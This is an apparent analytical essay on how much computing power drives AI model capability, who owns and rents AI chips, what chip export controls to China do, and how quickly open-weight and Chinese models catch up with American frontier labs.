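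The effect of compute also looks weaker among large models. When Mertens and colleagues analyzed only the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute added 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79. That would raise a score of 70% to about 79%, rather than 84%. At the lower rate, the 5,000-fold increase would account for about two-thirds of the growth at the frontier. This estimate rests on only 61 models, but they are the most relevant to the question.

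The rankings of real companies fit this reading. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI had compute equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, while Anthropic had at least a million but substantially less than OpenAI. Google owned more than either, but only part of its compute went to its frontier lab. Yet in November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Anthropic was adding compute very quickly during 2026, so it may have overtaken OpenAI in chips as well. But xAI didn't lead despite having more than half a million H100 equivalents, and it ended up renting one of its data centres to Anthropic.

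The study's data stop in March 2025, and it leaves out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues report that when those ten are included, frontier progress appears less dependent on scale, although scale remains the largest factor. Since then, nearly every leading developer has moved to reasoning models, and much of the compute for these models is used outside pre-training.

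### Experiments

Before a final training run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial data and trains models that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took only 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Two much smaller Chinese companies had to disclose their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of the $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of the $216 million at Z.ai (also called Zhipu).

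If most of the money is spent finding out what works, a follower who learns the answer can avoid some of that expense. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and MiniMax's share would also be about 12% without its video models. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

A company with more compute can also test more ideas, and test them at a scale large enough for the results to be informative. Some of its proprietary techniques are therefore a product of its compute. A study that counts only the compute used in final training runs will attribute this advantage to ingenuity, and so may understate what compute contributes. For example, the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI notes that the company's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

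### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer strengthens whatever led to success. Developers rely heavily on it to make reasoning models. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek reported using more than 10% as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, and named too little post-training compute as one reason open models struggled with hard tasks.

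Returns to compute in reinforcement learning differ from those in pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that success rates follow an S-shaped curve as compute increases, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Near the top of the curve, a company with a weak method gains little from buying more compute, and a rival with less compute but a better method might overtake it.

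Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* is more pessimistic about the returns. Using OpenAI's published results, he estimates that a developer would need 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute to match the gain from letting a model reason 100 times longer. Such increases were practical at first because developers started from almost nothing, but he expects them to become impractical soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning are thin, and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast. Both points are fair, but the second is less reassuring for a developer trying to lead, because the leader has to reach new capabilities before their cost has fallen.

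### Longer reasoning

A company can also get better answers by using more compute each time the model runs. This seems to give smaller companies a way to compete, since they could train a modest model and run it for longer on each question.

Developers can make up for less training compute by using more inference, but this is expensive. MIRI, a research institute that favours limits on AI training, estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that a developer who cuts training compute by a factor of ten must spend about 25 times more on inference to get the same result. Models with more training compute also scored higher at every inference budget, and larger models gained more from each extra token on long, difficult tasks. Training is a one-off cost that a company can spread over all its customers, whereas it pays for longer reasoning with every answer.

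Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that tests with modest compute limits can understate what a model can do. On hard cybersecurity tasks, a model might benefit from tens of millions of tokens per attempt. But models varied in how well they could use that many tokens, so extra inference compute most helps a company that already has a strong model.

Not every rise in inference costs pays for extra capability. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that costs also rise because people now give models bigger tasks. If a model uses ten times as many tokens on a task that would take a person ten times as long, the extra tokens may only reflect the size of the task.

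### Good researchers with fewer chips

Chinese labs provide the closest thing to a test of what talented people can do without the leading labs' compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI.

DeepSeek has done well with relatively little compute. It trained V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for Llama 3.1 405B, which *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes as comparable to V3 or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. Its chief executive has said that bans on shipping advanced chips have been the company's problem, never money.

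In July 2026, Moonshot AI, a Beijing company with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that early assessments put it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It came second to Fable 5 on one test of office work, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). A week before the launch, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese laboratories lacked the compute to reach the frontier. Its founder, Dylan Patel, later said that Moonshot's small team and strong research had made up for much of the deficit.

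Patel also pointed out that Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, and Moonshot did. So Kimi K3 is good evidence that talent and methods can offset a shortage of compute, but it doesn't show what Moonshot could do if American controls fully restricted its access to chips. K3 also wasn't much cheaper to run than GPT-5.6 Sol, averaging $0.94 per task compared with $1.04.

Chinese models have stayed behind American ones. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. DeepSeek estimated in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its new model trailed the best by three to six months on reasoning. In November 2026, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and Fable 5.2 scored 65, though Tom's Hardware notes that a recent change in the index's method accounts for some of the gap.

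A compute shortage may hurt even more once a model is finished. Days after Moonshot launched Kimi K2 in 2025, it publicly acknowledged complaints that the service was very slow. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* suggests that this shortage is one reason Chinese companies publish their weights, since others can then supply the computing power to run the models.

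### Talent, methods and data

Three rival explanations could account for who leads without giving compute the main role.

Talent matters, as Moonshot's success shows, but talented researchers tend to go to companies with more compute. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Rich companies can also poach experienced staff. This makes the effects of talent and money hard to separate in the data. When a company has both, whichever one a study measures will seem to explain the company's success.

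Better methods can save a lot of compute, but they don't obviously favour developers with less of it. A shortage of compute may push a laboratory to take risks on efficient designs, as DeepSeek has done. However, companies with plenty of compute produced many of the biggest advances, including modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Ideas also spread in both directions. Several developers built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, and OpenAI can read DeepSeek's papers.

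Data is a stronger rival to compute because a developer can get it by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Unlike most methods, distillation helps followers much more than leaders. DeepSeek used R1 to train a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%, so the student model can't be too small. Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it, though it acknowledges that the evidence is patchy.

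Distillation also depends on another company having built a stronger model and sold access to it. A laboratory that relies on distillation will struggle to surpass the model it copies from, and that model's owner can make this harder still by blocking suspicious users or keeping its best model private.

### Moonshot's forecast

In November 2026, an American rule began to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power in overseas data centres. The rule may provide better evidence than any of the comparisons so far, because it takes compute away from a laboratory while leaving its researchers in place.

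Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to at least twelve if it loses that access entirely, according to a person familiar with the company's operations cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The person said computing capacity in China couldn't make up the difference, and Kimi K4 might not arrive until around mid-2027. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the restrictions could delay it until 2027.

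The forecast comes from one unnamed source and describes a complete loss of access, which hasn't happened. It also concerns how often Moonshot can release models, not how good they will be. Still, a company that believed its methods could replace the missing chips would have little reason to expect such a delay.

The effect of compute is hard to isolate because OpenAI and Anthropic were tightening their defences against distillation at the same time, and unnamed sources blamed those defences for some of the delays at both Chinese companies. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance, but according to a second unnamed source in The Business Times, it has since turned to Google's and Meta's models for training data. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the loss of distillation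 to slow post-training fairly soon, which would delay the smaller updates between flagships. He expects the loss of compute to hinder the big pre-training runs behind the flagships.

If Chan is right, delays over the next year should help show which shortage hurts more. Z.ai has already provided a partial answer with GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models three or four times its size. Z.ai and DeepSeek are also working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for learning whether those chips can sustain long training runs. A leading model trained entirely on them would weaken the case for American chip controls, but it would weaken the case that compute matters only if Huawei had supplied far less compute than Nvidia supplies to the leaders.

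## Who owns the compute, and can newcomers get enough of it?

Five American companies own about 70% of the world's supply of computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips behind their models and rent computing power, as does Moonshot. A newcomer can also rent from the five companies, and can probably get enough to build a good model. Catching up with the leaders would take tens of billions of dollars, and the amount is rising quickly.

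### The owners

The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Another Epoch AI post gives their share as about two-thirds, with no explanation of the difference. The 71% figure has a published method and is consistent with the share of over 70% in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about a quarter of the total, equivalent to around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

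No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI uses chip makers' revenue and estimated prices to calculate how many were sold. It then assigns the chips to buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. The margins of error are wide. Google's own chips, called TPUs, come to nearly 4 million H100 equivalents, but the estimate runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million. That 1.4 million spread is about 7% of the world total of roughly 20 million, so the method can't reliably distinguish a two-thirds share from a 71% share.

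Chinese companies owned just over 5%, or about a million H100 equivalents. This leaves out chips they rent abroad and chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents in 2024 and 2025, which would raise China's share to between 7% and 13%.

All these estimates describe the end of 2025, and the owners have spent heavily since. The five hyperscalers spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the same quarter. That is roughly twice the computing power China officially owned at the end of 2025.

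The hyperscalers' share may well have grown, but legal ownership is becoming a less reliable sign of who controls the compute. Some of the new TPUs belong to a company that investors set up to lease them to Anthropic, so neither Google nor Anthropic owns them.

### The users

Owners don't devote all their chips to frontier models. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and ads to show, and about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute the leading developers use, whoever owns it. The last column of the table compares these estimates with the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents that were probably running at the time.

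| Developer | H100 equivalents used, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

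The five developers together used about 38%, but that share depends on how long buyers take to install new chips. The 16 million figure is based on a three-month delay after a sale. With a six-month delay, only about 12 million would have been running, and the five would have used about half of them. Epoch AI allows for this uncertainty when it estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of running compute and that the five together probably used less than half.

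At the end of 2025, at least half of the world's AI compute was probably not being used to build or run the leading developers' models. Some of it went to smaller developers, open-weight models, image generators and recommendation systems. A newcomer with enough money could in principle have outbid the companies using it.

That opportunity is shrinking. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, more than it reportedly spent in all of 2025. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI had enough computing equipment to draw 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power at the end of 2025, and some forecasters expected it and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026.

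In a simple projection by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. Their share reaches about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Epoch AI does not treat this as a forecast, because the leaders would start to run out of other people's chips to rent. They could then grow only as fast as the industry built new capacity, and the industry was already spending close to $1 trillion a year.

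### Landlord, investor and competitor

OpenAI rents compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips. Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon and Google. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic calls its cloud suppliers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports.

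Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and holds a stake of roughly 9%. It also supplies Anthropic with chips, sells access to Claude through its own cloud, and builds competing models. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. In return, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft over the coming years, whether or not it uses the capacity. Its infrastructure commitments total at least $518 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026).

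A supplier in this position can put pressure on a developer in several ways. When chips are scarce, Google has to decide how many new TPUs go to its own laboratory and how many to Anthropic. Existing contracts protect the capacity Anthropic has reserved, but not necessarily its place in the queue for the next generation of chips. A cloud company could also promote its own model to customers who would otherwise buy Claude. Anthropic warns of this in its filing, and adds that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms.

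Terms can also change when a contract is renegotiated. Microsoft used to give OpenAI 20% of the revenue it earned by running OpenAI's models for cloud customers. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received nothing from those sales, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI may have gained something else in exchange, so the change doesn't prove that Microsoft forced a bad deal on it.

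Anthropic's filing describes these dangers as risks, not as things its suppliers have done. A supplier that mistreated Anthropic would also hurt itself. Amazon, for example, would endanger both its stake in Anthropic and a customer worth $110 billion. Both developers also use several suppliers. OpenAI now rents from Google and Amazon as well as Microsoft, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun shipping a chip made for OpenAI. OpenAI is therefore much less dependent on Microsoft than when Marcus criticised the relationship in 2023, although it still relies on a handful of similar companies.

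AI companies are sometimes willing to rent compute to their competitors. xAI is renting Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Apparently the chips were worth more to xAI rented out than used to train its own models.

### What a newcomer would have to pay

A typical American data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's finance page. Its earlier estimate was $44 billion. Spread over the life of the equipment, the total is roughly $8.5 billion a year, but this depends heavily on how quickly the chips become obsolete. Epoch AI calculates about $13 billion a year if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

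Judging by the chips in OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, a site of that size would hold about 860,000 H100 equivalents, half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

A final training run costs much less than a data centre because the developer needs the chips for only a few months. Leading developers rarely publish the cost, but chip rental prices give a rough idea. In February 2025, Colossus 1 was the largest AI data centre, with about 200,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Renting that many for 90 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $860 million. Colossus 2, the largest data centre in late 2026, has nearly six times as many. Renting them all for 90 days at the same price would cost about $5 billion.

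These are illustrations, not the costs of actual runs, and they leave out the experiments that take up most research compute. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $480 million, less than a tenth of the total. *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (Dagens PS, 2026) cites Financial Times reporting that about a quarter of Anthropic's computing capacity serves paying customers and the rest goes to research and training. If each unit of capacity costs about the same, Anthropic now spends more than $7 billion every three months on developing models. A newcomer that raised only enough for a final run would have to get nearly everything right the first time.

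Building as much capacity as Anthropic used at the end of 2025 would cost roughly $50 billion. Building the 5 to 6 GW that forecasters expected each leader to have at the end of 2026 would cost $190 billion to $230 billion.

The newcomer wouldn't need all of this in cash. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how Anthropic arranged nearly $50 billion of debt for a project it had announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion:

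1. Investors set up a separate company and committed to lend it $34.5 billion.
2. That company buys TPUs as they become available and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money from the chips.
4. Broadcom, which profits from the sale of the chips, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

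Developers borrowed another $15.2 billion in the same way to build data centres for Anthropic. Fluidstack will lease the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google promised to cover some of the rent if Fluidstack fails to pay.

These promises made the loans cheaper. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the debt it doesn't support. On $30 billion, that difference would be about $800 million a year, though some of it is because the supported lenders are also repaid first.

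Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to hold back the leading developers soon, but newcomers may find it harder to raise money. Anthropic had fast-growing revenue and two large suppliers willing to back it. A start-up with no customers would have to persuade a company like Google or Broadcom to take the same risk, so suppliers can determine who gets to compete by choosing whom to back. The start-up would also be seeking money at the same time as the hyperscalers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in, as Understanding AI notes, and most of them buy servers 5% to 10% more cheaply than smaller cloud companies.

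xAI, which Elon Musk founded only in 2023, shows that a newcomer can still get in, but few founders can raise money as easily as Musk.

A company that only wants to stay close behind the leading developers needs far less compute than they do. MiniMax and Z.ai built competitive models with a small fraction of OpenAI's spending on research compute.

### Governments ration chips too

Money alone can't get Chinese developers unlimited compute, because the US Commerce Department decides how many advanced American chips they may buy. In December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China by 11 May 2026.

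If most of these were H200s, which can do about as much arithmetic as H100s, they would have nearly doubled the compute that China officially owned. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. One US department had approved sales to buyers including Tencent and Alibaba, which are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. On that estimate, the number of licences Washington grants will matter more to Chinese developers over the next few years than the chips Huawei can build.

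According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule on overseas computing that Commerce issued on 16 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The control therefore applies to the chips, not the rental of computing power. This seems to avoid the legal problem that weakened the order against Anthropic, since nobody disputes that shipping a chip to another country is an export. On 23 November, Commerce put Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them. Congress is considering a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and on giving Chinese companies remote access to them.

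The alternative for China is to use its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses 170 megawatts, cost an estimated $6.4 billion and provides the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of Colossus 2. It cost about the same per gigawatt as a typical American site but provides a little over half as much computing power per gigawatt. If the estimates are right, Huawei is paying nearly twice as much for each unit of compute.

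### Renting

American newcomers need no licence to rent chips in the United States, and they don't have to rent from the largest cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft took 67% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026), but dozens of smaller companies also rent out AI chips. CoreWeave, one of these smaller companies, owned about 850,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025.

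Price and availability are bigger obstacles. The hourly cost of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that by June, demand for the output of AI models seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. The leaders also reserve capacity years ahead, which leaves less for anyone who can't make a similar commitment. A newcomer can probably rent several thousand chips for an experiment without much trouble, but would find it much harder to get several hundred thousand in one place.

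### Public computing programmes

Governments have tried to give researchers and small companies an alternative, but their machines are small by comparison. Britain's Isambard-AI, which came fully into service in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips roughly as powerful as H100s, or about 0.5% of Colossus 2's computing power. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, has around 24,000 similar chips, or about 2%. The main American programme for academics, the National AI Research Resource pilot, mostly distributes time on machines that government laboratories, universities and companies already run.

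Governments are planning larger projects. The European Union wants to support several "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and in October 2025 the US Energy Department announced a system of the same size, called Solstice, for Argonne National Laboratory. If each chip had the computing power of two and a half H100s, as Nvidia's recent models do, one of these sites would have about a fifth of Colossus 2's current capacity. But the capacity of the largest site has been doubling every seven months, so the government-backed sites will be an even smaller fraction of the largest one by the time they are built.

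Public machines are limited in size and are usually shared among many projects. A company that trained a model on one would still have to pay for the chips to serve its customers. The programmes are more useful for letting academics study and test AI than for creating another company like OpenAI.

### Training across many sites

Howard's idea of pooling volunteers' gaming chips would be slowed by communication between the chips. During training, they must repeatedly exchange updates so that they all keep working on the same model. Data centres have very fast connections for this, but over the internet the chips would spend much of their time waiting for updates.

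Researchers have partly solved this problem by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes, which greatly reduces how often they need to communicate. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens across three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a sixtieth of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek R1.

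Long-distance training works, but a group of volunteers would also need an enormous number of chips. Companies that already own several large data centres can use the same techniques to link them, so better long-distance training may help the hyperscalers at least as much as it helps outsiders.

### Competition law

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Anthropic and its two main suppliers, Amazon and Google. The deals typically required the developer to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. Some also required the developer to consult the investor on certain decisions, gave the investor certain exclusive rights, or let it see confidential technical and financial information. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and for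 competitors to get chips and skilled engineers. They did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

Other authorities have been reluctant to intervene. Britain's competition regulator reviewed Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic in 2024 and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in 2025, and decided that none of them qualified for a full merger investigation. In its case against Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department first asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped that request in March 2025 and asked only for advance notice of new investments. Anthropic still tells investors that its ties to the cloud companies could attract more antitrust scrutiny.

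Merger law is a poor fit for these deals because the investors hold minority stakes and the developers remain separate companies. An authority could more usefully target particular terms, for instance by banning exclusive contracts or stopping a cloud company from passing a customer's data to its own AI laboratory. Those measures would protect developers that already have chips but do less for newcomers that can't get any. Forcing Amazon to sell its stake in Anthropic wouldn't increase the supply of chips. Requiring cloud companies to set aside some capacity for small developers would help newcomers more directly, but while chips are scarce it would also take capacity from someone else.

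## How long does a lead bought with compute last?

A developer that can't afford to build a frontier model today can wait for the cost to fall, and at the moment the wait is short. The best open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies with far less compute than the American leaders, yet they match the best closed models roughly four to eight months after those come out. By then the leaders have newer models, so the followers are still behind. Whether an older level of capability is good enough depends on what people want the model for.

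### The open-weight lag

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had put the lag at three months. Both figures come from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models with no benchmarks in common.

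The change from three months to four probably means little, because the scores are imprecise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with an error range of 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, found a longer lag. In April it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and judged it about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and estimates both by finding the values that best fit the results. On the resulting scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14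 times as high.

The gap was smaller in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the overall performance of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and the hacking performance of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also reports a four-month gap for GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks. But on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it.

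The table adds two newer results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Measurement | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Capabilities Index | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Nine benchmarks, GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
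| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These numbers show no clear trend. UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap in hacking ability seems to have narrowed by July. But Epoch AI's October figure is back at the low end of that range.

The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference between Epoch AI's and CAISI's estimates. Developers can tune a model towards public benchmarks, and the questions can accidentally leak into training data. CAISI therefore includes tests that developers haven't seen, such as PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another language. V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on a public science exam (90% to 91%) but trailed it on PortBench (44% to 60%). *How far behind are open models?* compared 17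 benchmarks and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private ones and 4 to 6 months on public ones, a difference close to that between the two organisations' estimates.

The estimates from Epoch AI and CAISI also compare slightly different things. Epoch AI averages over several months of open and closed models, while CAISI takes one Chinese model at a time and weights each field equally, so hacking counts for a lot. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants China to stay behind, so it might be expected to find a long lag, but it chose its benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results. Its estimate that GLM-5.2 is four months behind on hacking is also as favourable to the Chinese model as anything the British found.

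Developers' own figures are much more flattering. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. In August, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important hacking benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Epoch AI later estimated, using its broader hacking index, that the same model was at least six months behind.

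How long a lead lasts can depend heavily on the task, as Kimi K3's results show. K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building web pages and other user interfaces, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But a week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind the best models at cyberattacks. On a 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 was also given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, and it could not use any of them to run code of its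 choosing, the most serious kind of attack. The best models did so with 20 of the 41 on average.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reports corresponds to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

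### The catch-up sum

Suppose that reaching some level of ability takes *R* units of training compute today, and that better methods cut the requirement by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years the requirement is $R/g^t$. A follower with *k* times less compute has $R/k$, so it reaches that level when $g^t = k$:

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

| Yearly fall in the requirement (*g*) | Wait with 10 times less compute | Wait with 100 times less compute |
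|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 13-fold | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

The 13-fold figure is Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate of how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score is falling. This is the cost of running a model, which can fall a long way without training getting any cheaper. For example, a developer can spend heavily on a large model and then use it to train a small one that gives nearly the same answers at a fraction of the price. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that running costs fell five- to tenfold a year. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, that paper's estimate of the efficiency gain was about threefold after adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

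Estimates for training vary more. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes *g* about 2.8. The study covers only pre-training, so it leaves out later gains from reasoning training and distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

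MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* comes closest to describing a follower's position, because it tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far. Its headline figure is an average with subjective weights, so the median, about 16-fold per year, seems safer. With *g* between 3 and 16, a follower with a tenth of the compute should reach a given level between ten months and two years after the leader.

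Some followers have been much quicker. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has a score of 142.0 and an estimated training compute of 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Three months later, DeepSeek released a new version of R1 that scored 142.2 with about an eighth of the compute. The sum predicts a wait of nearly two years at *g* = 3, and six months even at *g* = 60.

General progress can't explain a jump like that in three months. The calculation assumes that the leader used no more compute than it needed, but leaders often use more because they are trying things nobody has done before. Given the wide spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found, a follower with good methods can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute without waiting. The follower may also have trained its model on answers from the leader's model.

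The calculation also leaves out growth in compute. If methods improve threefold a year and the follower's compute also triples each year, the follower closes a tenfold gap to today's frontier in about a year. But if the leader's compute grows at the same rate, the follower remains about a year behind the leader.

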